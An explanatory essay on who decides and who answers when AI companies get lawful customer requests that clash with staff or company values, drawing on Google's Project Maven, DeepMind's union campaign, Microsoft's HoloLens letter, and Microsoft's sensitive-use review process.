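# How AI companies share responsibility for customer requests that conflict with their values

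## What these conflicts are and what sharing responsibility means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes receive requests that are legal but that their own people think are wrong. A police force asks for face recognition in its patrol cars, or a defence ministry wants a language model with no limits beyond the law. Several people at the company usually take part in the decision. A salesperson brings in the deal, a committee may review it, an executive signs it, and engineers would have to build the product. Since at least 2018, when staff protests pushed Google out of a Pentagon project, the industry has argued about which of these people should decide and who should answer for the result.

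A *conflicting request* is a lawful demand from a customer that clashes with the values of the staff who would carry it out, or with principles the company has published. The definition excludes unlawful requests because a company can refuse those on legal grounds, without appealing to anyone's conscience. An engineer who thinks a lawful request breaks a published principle can cite the company's own text, while one who objects on personal values alone has to persuade others or refuse.

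Google's military work has moved back and forth between these two cases. The company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, before it had published any AI principles, so the staff who protested in early 2018 had no specific rule to cite. That June it issued principles that prohibited weapons work, as Bloomberg reported in *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). It removed that prohibition in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). By the spring of 2026 it had agreed that the US military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and the staff who objected could no longer cite the 2018 rule. The kind of conflict a request creates therefore depends partly on the current wording of the company's principles,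 which the company can change.

The boundary with unlawful requests is also less clear than it sounds. Several US laws seem to forbid mass surveillance of citizens, but legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which has much the same effect.

Engineers use "developer" for a person who writes software, but lawmakers use it for a company. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* summarises a law that Colorado's governor signed in May 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* sets out the law's separate duties for "developers" of automated decision tools and for the "deployers" that use them. Developers must, for instance, keep compliance records for three years. "The developer is responsible" can therefore seem to blame an engineer for an employer's choice, or the reverse. "Company" or "supplier" is clearer for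 the firm, and "engineer" or "staff" for the people.

### When a conflict comes to light

A conflict can surface at five points, which differ in who can object and how much would be lost by stopping.

- At the sale, before anyone has built anything. In 2020 Google's cloud unit considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against it, because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Microsoft turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted to run a face scan whenever officers pulled someone over, but agreed to supply a prison, as VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* records.
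- In the contract. Google's 2026 agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts say the wording does not bind the Pentagon, Nolan reports, and one researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said many colleagues did not know the deal existed.
- During building. In early 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to work on an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates computers from other networks and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources said that a senior executive postponed the feature; another said that the engineers got its scope reduced.
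- After deployment. In 2021 an ethics committee in Google's cloud unit put under review a service, released in 2015, that sorted photos of people by four facial expressions, Reuters reported. A supplier can only reconsider uses it knows about, though. While Google was still negotiating its classified deal in 2026, more than 580 employees signed a letter warning that the company could not monitor what the military did with its models on air-gapped networks, according to The Next Web.
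- At renewal. Google served out the Maven contract and let it expire.

An AI company can refuse a customer most easily at the time of sale, but that is also when it knows least, because the customer hasn't used the system yet. By the time the use becomes clear, the company has a contract to honour and, at least on a classified network, may be unable to see what the customer is doing.

Some conflicts never surface, because the people who might object do not hear what the work is for. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. One was a technical lead at a firm that built virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

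### The scheduling case

*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) contains a useful example of a conflict that nobody sees at the time of sale. Roberts and Zarrin devised it for interviews about agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision.

A supplier's agent assigns field jobs to a customer's workers based on their past performance, location and availability. Early tests look good, though some workers get more jobs than others and the gap may reinforce itself. An engineer suggests a change to the algorithm that would curb this but make it somewhat less efficient. Then the supplier learns that many customers are turning the agent's recommendations into performance measures, which affect bonuses, promotions and ratings that can get someone fired. Over time, the agent turns out to favour people who start at certain hours and will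 work overtime, who tend to be men, younger workers and people without children. Finally, a group of the workers who lost out goes to the press, even though the agent had passed every required review.

The customer in this story asked for an efficient schedule and then found a second use for the output. Nobody asked for discrimination. As the script proceeds, the supplier first learns what customers do with the recommendations and then learns who this hurts. The press coverage doesn't make the assignments any more unfair, so a person whose answer changes only after the coverage is probably reasoning about reputation.

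Roberts and Zarrin designed their scenarios to be answerable without legal knowledge, so the scheduling case counts as a lawful request. In real life it might not be lawful, since a pattern like this one could lead to a discrimination claim.

### Duty, authority and blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four senses of the word from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing something, having the tasks or duties of a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. When a customer's request conflicts with an AI company's values, the practical questions are who has a duty to act, who has the authority to decide, and who can be blamed.

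These can fall on different people. The engineer who noticed the lopsided assignments arguably has a duty to speak up, but she doesn't have the authority to make the product less efficient. A product manager, who sets the product's priorities, might have that authority. Only the customer decides whether the agent's output counts towards a dismissal. If a newspaper reports on the case, any of them may be blamed, whatever they were able to do.

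Porter and colleagues also propose tests for whether a company has assigned a role fairly. One is that the task should not conflict with the person's other duties. A conflicting request fails that test almost by definition, at least if the objector is right about the ethics.

Staff may believe a colleague has the authority to decide when that colleague sees their own role differently. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about generative AI. Earlier research had found that engineers and ethics staff regard product managers as the people who decide. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that leaders set. One said of the checks before a launch, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". In the survey, 77% said that unclear ideas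 of what responsibility looks like were a problem for them or their team.

Others place responsibility outside the company. An engineer who built translation software told Widder and Nafus that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". An older interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), also reports that developers who cared about preventing harm still left the main responsibility with users. Interviews like these can show only how people talk about responsibility, not who should have it.

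According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it, had a practical chance to do otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a duty or of the ordinary standard of care for others. In practice, people often assign blame more crudely. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs blame for the output of a system that other people created. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability. She had been negligent, but investigators had also documented many engineering failures, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

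Blame can also fall on the supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). The court found it plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In mid-2026 the judge rejected most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss (Fellows, 2026). These rulings let the claims proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

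### The problem of many hands

Several groups contributed to what happened to the workers in the scheduling case, and each contribution looks defensible even though the result does not. The engineers made the agent efficient, as their managers wanted. The reviewers applied the criteria they had. The customer's managers needed a measure for bonuses and used one that was already available.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to hold whoever is in charge responsible, or the group as a whole, but he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome by what they did or failed to do,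 and whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) responds to common excuses in organisations, the most familiar being "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not hard to build, so Google could easily have found other engineers for it. Google can now make a similar excuse, since OpenAI, xAI and others have accepted much the same military terms. Thompson replies that if the excuse clears one replaceable person, it clears all of them, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient cause. This seems right as a test of blame, but an engineer can't use it to judge whether refusing would do any good, which may be what she most wants to know.

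Ignorance excuses a person only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still not excused if mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, a supplier whose business is ranking workers should probably expect some employers to use the rankings. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No one is obviously responsible for "discrimination at the customer's firm", but someone is very likely responsible for the failure to re-examine the agent after the supplier learned that it affected dismissals, and one could find out who.

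Even so, he concedes, the harm an organisation does can exceed everything one could fairly charge to its members, added together. His remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to watch how the organisation makes its decisions and to change the process where it is faulty. They need independence and inside knowledge, and the more they depend on insiders for the knowledge the less independent they are. Company review processes such as Microsoft's attempt something of the sort. They also add hands, as Thompson admits of his own proposal, and *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when several roles, teams and levels share responsibility for an AI system, accountability can thin out until no one is answerable. (Whether people also behave less responsibly when they decide in groups is a separate question, which psychologists have tested by experiment.)

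### Three ways of reasoning about the same case

Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI about the scheduling case, a case about a pushy sales agent and a case about a purchasing agent that favoured low-emission suppliers. Each interview took 30 minutes and covered ten sub-scenarios, four of them about scheduling. Most people talked about the law, company policy and what made business sense for someone in their job. They rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy against each other, although the researchers had expected them to.

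The researchers sorted the answers into three styles. In customer-centred answers, participants stressed legality and the customer's right to choose, and treated the software as a neutral tool. "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" asked one software engineer, referring to a note-taking program. In design-centred answers, participants relied on technical safeguards and company policy, and wanted a person to make the final decision. In ethics-centred answers, they held the supplier to a higher standard than the law does. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager, who reasoned this way in eight of the ten sub-scenarios. Most participants had one dominant style, and few combined all three.

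Eleven interviews are too few to show how common each style is or whether it is linked to a person's job, though technical staff leaned towards design, while product and project staff split between customers and ethics. The researchers sorted the answers by interpretation and acknowledge that some could have fit another style. They did not check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. One engineering manager is an example of design-centred reasoning in one passage and of steady customer focus in another. The cases were also hypothetical, so no one risked a sale or a job by answering. The interviews still support the modest conclusion that people in the same trade, given the same facts, reason from quite different starting points.

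Each style roughly matches a position on who should decide. The customer-centred style has the closest match, the view that the customer should decide within the law. Design-centred reasoning relies on policy and checks, so it leans towards letting the company decide through review, although the human who makes the final decision could also work for the customer. The ethics-centred style has the weakest match. Its adherents thought the *supplier* owed society more than compliance, but someone could agree and still deny that any single engineer may block a sale. The view that the people who do the work may refuse it needs a further premise, that carrying out a task gives a person some say over whether to do it.

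## The view that the people who do the work may refuse it

People who defend this view argue that whoever helps to build a system shares responsibility for what it does. *Conscientious refusal* is an employee's refusal, on moral grounds, to do assigned work. An engineer can refuse alone by declining a task or asking for a different one, or with colleagues through a petition, a strike or a union.

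In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind's London office were trying to form a union, largely over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Managers had told them that Israel used their work only for administration. One employee replied that it was "still helping make genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google disputes the premise. A spokesperson said that Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", according to a statement reproduced in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). But the employee's argument would still apply if Google were right about the workloads, because it rests on the idea that anyone who makes a wrong cheaper takes part in it. That standard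 might cover even the office caterers, so anyone who relies on it also has to say how direct a contribution must be before it counts.

Builders also know things about a system that salespeople and customers do not. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the Pentagon's use of Gemini carried "huge risks" because Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for such uses. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, called computing professionals "the first line of defense against the misuse of technology" in her preface to the society's code of ethics, ACM (2018). But engineers who know what a model can do often don't know what a customer does with it, so their expertise is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them decide.

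The last argument for this view is that an order does not excuse the person who follows it. This fits the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out, which include a practical chance to do otherwise. An engineer who would lose her job by refusing has less of a chance than one who can ask for other work, so a right to refuse makes it fairer to hold engineers responsible. Some engineers may not welcome that, because once a company gives them a real option to leave a project, those who stay can no longer say they had no choice.

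### What the professional codes require

Two codes of ethics address what an engineer should do when duties to client, employer and public collide. The older one dates from the late 1990s. The ACM and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, adopted it jointly for software engineers, and Communications of the ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* prints it in full. Its drafters listed the principles in the order in which engineers should consider them. An early version began with the product, and the final one begins with the public. Engineers must serve the best interests of client and employer, but only in ways "consistent with the public interest". Several clauses bear on a conflicting request:

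- 1.02: Engineers shall balance their own interests, and those of employer, client and users, against "the public good".
- 1.03: They shall approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and, among other things, that it does not diminish privacy or quality of life.
- 2.07: They shall "identify, document, and report significant issues of social concern" to the employer or client.
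- 2.09: They may work against the interests of a client or employer only if "a higher ethical concern is being compromised", and they must then tell the employer or another suitable authority about it.
- 5.11: Managers shall "not ask a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with this Code".
- 5.12: Managers shall "not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project".

Under these rules, the engineer in the scheduling case would have to report the lopsided assignments, and she could arguably withhold her approval of the agent. No clause explicitly gives her a right to refuse the work, so she would have to infer one from the ban on asking her to violate the code.

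The ACM's own code of 2018 comes closer. Under clause 2.6, when a professional decides whether to take on an assignment, her own ethical judgment "should be the final guide". Those words plainly support refusal, but they come at the end of a clause headed "Perform work only in areas of competence", most of which concerns people who lack a skill the job needs. They could mean only that an engineer should not take on work she would do badly. But under the same clause she should also assess whether the work is advisable, so it seems defensible to read it more broadly, as letting her refuse work she could do well but thinks is wrong. Clause 2.9 is similarly ambiguous. Where misuse or harm is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system", but that clause is about computer security.

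The ACM's position on orders is clearer. It warns in clause 1.2 that actions, "including those that accomplish assigned duties, may lead to harm", and obliges those responsible to undo or reduce the harm. In clause 2.3 it requires professionals to follow their employer's policies "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". Someone who thinks a rule is unethical should consider challenging it through existing channels before breaking it, and anyone who breaks it must "accept responsibility for that action".

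Neither code specifies what the public good requires. An engineer who believes that a democracy's army needs the best software and one who believes the opposite can both cite the same clauses in good faith. The codes also have little force against an employer, since the ACM can discipline only its own members. In practice, they are probably useful as something to cite in an argument. After the 2018 code came out, one young programmer commented, "Now I know what to tell my boss", according to The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*.

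### Refusing alone, and moving to other work

The nine Google engineers who would not build the air gap refused a particular task. A milder option is to ask for a transfer, which Microsoft offered its staff in 2018.

That October an open letter attributed to Microsoft employees urged the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a ten-year Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. They wrote that many of them "don't believe that what we build should be used for waging war". Microsoft replied that it could not verify the letter and had already submitted its bid, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid*. Later that month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company would keep supplying the US military and would support employees who wanted to move to a different project or team.

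In the simplest case, a transfer suits both sides. The engineer keeps her job and avoids work she thinks is wrong, and the customer still gets the product. If she mainly wants no part in the project, a transfer gives her most of what she could ask for. It does not help the people the project may harm, and it may make things worse for them, because the people most likely to notice a problem leave the team.

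It also assumes that the employee knows what her work is for and that some other work at the company is free of the problem. Sofia Liguori's case fits neither assumption well. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently and later learned about Project Nimbus. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and she resigned in October. She told Breese that she now thinks of her old work as "building the nice face of the devil". Her project had no military purpose, so she had no military task to refuse, and a transfer could hardly have moved her further from military work.

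An anonymous DeepMind employee writes in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that modern models "can quite easily generalise beyond the context for which they were trained", so engineers may contribute to military AI without intending to. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer. The employee writes that union members want to be able to step away from work that violates their morals, but can get that protection only "through political means". Staff who object to how a general-purpose product is used have to influence the contract, and one person declining a task seldom does that.

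### Project Maven

The best-known success of collective refusal is the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google joined in 2017. The Pentagon wanted software that could identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, because analysts were struggling to watch all of it. Google said its technology was for non-offensive uses. Many employees learned of the contract only in early 2018, when the news spread inside the company and then reached the press.

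In April, staff sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that eventually gathered about 4,000 signatures. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war and could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties. They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Several employees resigned, including the engineer Laura Nolan. In early June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

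Pichai published the company's AI principles within days. They ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The signers did not get everything they wanted, because Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Still, the principles affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the JEDI competition, saying it was unsure the contract would fit the principles. The Microsoft letter credited the "thousands of Google workers" who had spoken out.

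The protesters never had authority over the contract. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that staff apply pressure by pointing out the problem and succeed by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". That pressure was strong in 2018 because Google competed hard for engineers and Maven was a small contract for a company of its size.

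The same method failed in 2026. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* reports that the staff letter against the classified Pentagon deal drew more than 600 signatures, some from directors and vice presidents, but Google signed the deal anyway. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent it. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes a lunch with Google's chief scientist and a proposed framework that was not evaluated.

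Laura Nolan blames layoffs and cost-cutting for the staff's loss of influence. She also says Google learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Both explanations are plausible, but two protests are too few to tell which mattered most. Google's rivals had also accepted similar military terms by 2026, but not by 2018. The later letter drew far fewer signatures, about a thousand at the last count Nolan gives, so its failure doesn't show that a protest on the scale of Maven's would fail today.

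### The HoloLens letter

In February 2019, a group of Microsoft employees wrote to Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a US Army contract worth up to $479 million. The company had won the contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over what the wearer sees, for soldiers in training and combat. The employees asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop all weapons development and publish an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may not do with a product. They also wanted an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce that policy and publicly confirm that Microsoft was complying.

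The employees also rejected Smith's offer of transfers. They argued that it ignored the company's failure to properly tell workers how customers would use their work. Some engineers had contributed to HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings and cars.

Microsoft kept the contract. Had it agreed to the board, the power to decide would have passed from executives to outsiders rather than to the staff, and the outsiders might have approved uses that the signers opposed. The demand also fits poorly with the idea that people are responsible for their own work, because it leaves the judgment to somebody else. A board with power to enforce appeals to employees because it can keep working after a petition has lost momentum.

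### The union campaign at DeepMind

Seven years later the DeepMind organisers combined both ideas, asking for an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo reports that they also demanded stronger protection for whistleblowers. They wanted Google to end all use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025. According to ZNetwork's anonymous author, Google dropped the pledge without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team and ignored a petition in which several hundred employees opposed the change.

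The Communication Workers Union (CWU) balloted its members at DeepMind, and 98% backed a bid for recognition. Headlines in May 2026 announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, but the staff as a whole had not voted. After the ballot, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 people at the London office. Organisers were also considering "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work likely to bring major improvements to products such as Gemini.

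Google rejected the move by DeepMind's UK staff to unionise on 20 May, but offered to meet the unions through ACAS, a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). By 1 December a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching, and the organisers still wanted any collective agreement to include a right to refuse, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Management argued that the law lets employees bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

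If management is right about the law, the union could win the ballot and still be unable to force a discussion of military contracts. A right to decline assignments is at least close to ordinary working conditions, because it concerns what an employer may ask of an employee, while a ban on certain customers concerns what the company sells. Google could therefore grant the first demand and refuse the second, which would be something like a firmer version of Microsoft's 2018 offer. That would not have kept Liguori from leaving, because Liguori had no assignment to decline.

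### Objections and replies

Critics of staff refusal point out that nobody elected the staff. Nadella made a similar argument for the HoloLens contract, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. This argument seems weak against an individual who declines a task. She governs no one by declining, and the army can still find another engineer. The executives who would otherwise decide are also unelected. An election gives a government authority over its soldiers, but it doesn't oblige a software engineer at a private firm to work for the army.

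The objection has more force against the demand that Google stop serving two countries' militaries altogether, because meeting that demand would decide the matter for colleagues, shareholders and the customer. DeepMind's managers at first told staff that unions were undemocratic. Steinhorn answers that unions exist to negotiate for everyone who takes part. A ballot would give the organisers a mandate from 1,200 employees in London, but not from the public in the countries whose militaries they want Google to stop serving.

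Staff also disagree among themselves. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* notes that about 200 DeepMind workers, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. The 98% in the CWU's ballot came from people who had already joined a union. Employees' silence is hard to interpret as either support or opposition, because some had not heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it, and others may have feared the consequences of speaking up.

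An individual right to refuse works well when employees disagree, because each person decides for herself and colleagues who want to do military work can do it. The right would also have to protect unpopular objections, such as an engineer's objection to a customer most of her team admires. But it stays individual only while enough people are willing to do the work. If everyone who could do a job refuses, they have a veto in practice, and the air-gap engineers came close to having one by either account of what followed. Collective demands need some way to measure how many workers support them. A union ballot does this better than a petition, though a vote for a union is not a vote on any particular contract.

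The remaining objection is that someone else will do the work, and in the famous cases someone did. The Maven programme continued after Google left, and Computer Weekly notes reports that the US military has used it for targeting in the Iran war. Google also left the JEDI competition, and Microsoft still bid. The employees behind the Microsoft letter asked workers at any company that picked up the contract to refuse as well, and wrote that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position". This agrees with Thompson's view that being replaceable does not excuse anyone from blame. But stopping a project this way would require workers at every capable supplier to refuse, and US tech workers have little of the organisation this would take. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

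How easily a company can replace the people who refuse also depends on who they are. Former and current Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and AI spending had weakened their bargaining power. Steinhorn's sources at DeepMind say the London researchers are scarce, management worries about losing them, and the lab has had no layoffs in years. Both accounts can be true, since a few hundred specialists may have leverage that most of Google's workforce has lost. The specialists told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

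## The view that the company should decide through review and escalation

How much staff can achieve by refusing depends on how many of them object and how hard they are to replace. People who want the company to decide think neither should determine what happens to a customer's request. They favour *escalation*, passing a decision from the person who met the problem to someone with more authority or expertise. An *escalation policy* states in writing which requests employees must pass on, to whom and by when, and who may refuse them. A *review board* is a standing group that examines individual requests or projects against the company's principles. Under such a system, an engineer must raise her concerns but doesn't have to win the argument herself.

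Microsoft is a good test of this view because it has published its process, an account of one case from start to finish, and some yearly figures.

### What review adds

To judge whether police should scan drivers' faces, someone has to know how often the software mistakes one person for another, whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others, what officers do after a match, and how a driver could contest one. Few people know all of this. An engineer may know the error rates, and a salesperson may know how the police plan to use the software. Microsoft's review team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, public policy, social science and law, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). For complex cases, it can also consult a "Sensitive Uses Panel" of colleagues who know about subjects such as human rights and privacy. Reviewers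 can also ask the customer questions, which few engineers get to do.

Specialists can estimate how many drivers the police would wrongly stop, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many is too many. Microsoft's six AI principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) don't settle that question either, because a police chief and an engineer could accept all six and still disagree about the patrol cars.

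A large company also gets similar requests in different offices. If each team followed its own conscience, a police force that one team turned away could get the same software from another. A board with a record of past cases can treat similar customers alike and explain why it treated others differently. But later reviewers will tend to follow past decisions, so they can repeat a bad one. Outsiders also can't check whether two cases were alike when they see only the few that Microsoft writes up.

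Escalation also makes it easier for an employee to object, because filing a report is following a rule, while refusing alone puts her job at risk and forces her to defend a moral position against her manager. Microsoft tells every employee in its training material to report and escalate sensitive uses, so a seller who flags a lucrative deal is doing what the company asked.

This relief is only partial. If the reviewers approve the request, somebody still has to build the system, and the published process has no provision for an engineer who disagrees to step aside. The reviewers decide what the company will do, but not whether that engineer should take part. Someone could therefore support both company review and an individual right to refuse, at least while enough colleagues are willing to do the work.

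### The three triggers

*Sensitive use* is Microsoft's term for an AI use that staff must report for extra review. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page that offers the company's process as a starting point for other businesses, lists three triggers, any one of which is enough to require a report.

- Denial of consequential services: the AI might directly deny a person something important, such as credit, housing, insurance, education, a job or health care.
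- Risk of harm: it might create a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm. Examples include life-or-death decisions in the military and almost anything that involves children.
- Infringement of human rights: it might significantly restrict someone's freedom, privacy, expression or right to assemble, as policing can.

A trigger leads to a review, and most of the examples Microsoft has published ended in approval with conditions.

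The exact wording matters in borderline cases such as the scheduling agent that Roberts and Zarrin devised. The agent assigns field jobs and doesn't directly deny anyone employment, so a salesperson with this list might fairly conclude there was nothing to report. A fuller version appears in *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who co-founded and chaired the company's AI ethics committee. It covers misuse as well as use, and it includes effects on the terms on which a person gets employment, which would seem to include bonuses and promotions. Microsoft's two latest annual reports also refer to "foreseeable use or misuse". Under that wording, a supplier that could foresee employers using the agent's schedules to rate workers' performance should report the agent before selling it.

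All versions of the triggers concern what a system might do to people, so they don't cover an employee's objection to the customer itself. The DeepMind employee who thought that even administrative software made a war cheaper would probably have had nothing to report under Microsoft's rules if the software itself threatened nobody's rights or safety. The process therefore handles conflicts with the company's published principles better than conflicts with an employee's own values.

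### The police request, step by step

The training page follows a request from a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes. It would check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The process had seven possible steps:

1. An employee reports the request. In this case someone entered all three uses in a central submission tool. Microsoft trains sellers as well as engineers to recognise the triggers, so a report can come in before anyone signs a contract.
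2. The tool sends the report to the local Responsible AI Champion, or "Champ". Champs are employees whom their own leaders have nominated to advise colleagues, in addition to their full-time jobs. Microsoft wants them to focus on informing decision-makers "instead of policing".
3. The Champ works with the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that maintains the company's AI rules and manages cases. Together with the staff who deal with the customer, they gather the facts and assess how the system would affect individuals and society.
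4. They look for precedent. If an earlier case has already produced guidance for a similar request, they may not need to go any higher.
5. If there is no such guidance, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, a group of experts within the Aether Committee.
6. The working group can pass a case up to the Aether Committee itself, the ethics committee that Horvitz and Brad Smith founded in 2016. The committee advised senior leaders, often by giving them several options and the trade-offs of each, according to Eric Horvitz's website.
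7. The Senior Leadership Team decides novel cases with a high impact.

All three police uses went to the working group. Microsoft says this was because they touched on one or more of the sensitive uses, but that is true of every case in the system, so it doesn't explain why some cases are escalated and others stay with the Champ. The working group decided on each use separately, and the published account of the request ends with those decisions.

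The group declined to support the use of face recognition in traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the software's mistakes. Face recognition is less reliable in uncontrolled surroundings, and studies had found that it was more likely to misidentify women and minorities, whom the police might then wrongly detain. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea.

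The group allowed the two prison uses, but only as a limited proof of concept. Microsoft set four conditions: people had to keep appropriate control over the system, the agency and Microsoft had to exchange feedback, the agency had to train the staff who would use the system, and it had to consult Microsoft about any deployment beyond the agreed uses.

Microsoft followed the same pattern when it refused the Californian police but agreed to supply a prison, as VOA recorded. Smith explained both decisions at a Stanford conference in April 2019. The Californian agency had wanted to compare drivers' faces with a database of suspects. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) quotes him as saying "we said this technology is not your answer". GeekWire notes that Microsoft had also refused to let a foreign city use its software on cameras in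 public spaces. Weiss (2019) explains that the prison was a more self-contained environment. Presumably the software would have fewer faces to confuse in a prison, and staff could check a doubtful match against other records. Claims Journal reports that a Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers it had turned down, so it is unclear whether the agency on the training page is the one in California.

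The police case is good evidence of what review can do. The reviewers judged each part of the request separately and reached different answers for reasons they could explain to the customer. A salesperson might have accepted the whole request, and an engineer who objected to police work might have refused all of it. But Microsoft chose this case to teach its process, so the case can't show how the process usually goes.

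The reasons also leave out some of what people object to. The working group called the traffic-stop use "premature", which implies that the answer could change once the software improves. Someone who thinks the police shouldn't be able to identify every driver at the roadside would worry more as the software improved, because greater accuracy would make this easier. Errors are easier to control in a prison, but prisoners are less able than drivers to challenge them. The four conditions set duties for the agency and Microsoft, but none gives prisoners a way to complain.

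Microsoft later replaced case-by-case decisions on police sales with a general rule. In June 2020, Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*. The promise, as he worded it, would not clearly have prevented a trial of the technology in a prison. He spoke a day after Amazon's announcement, so events outside the company may have mattered more than the precedents its reviewers had built up. By 2025 Microsoft also supplied face recognition only to approved customers, and government agencies had to meet strict criteria first.

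### Who runs the process now

The training page still lists the Aether working group as the route for hard cases, but that route appears to have closed. According to Eric Horvitz's website, Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and the sensitive-use programme then moved to the new office. The website describes the path through the main committee in the past tense. Aether now advises senior leaders, the Office and engineering teams on new questions.

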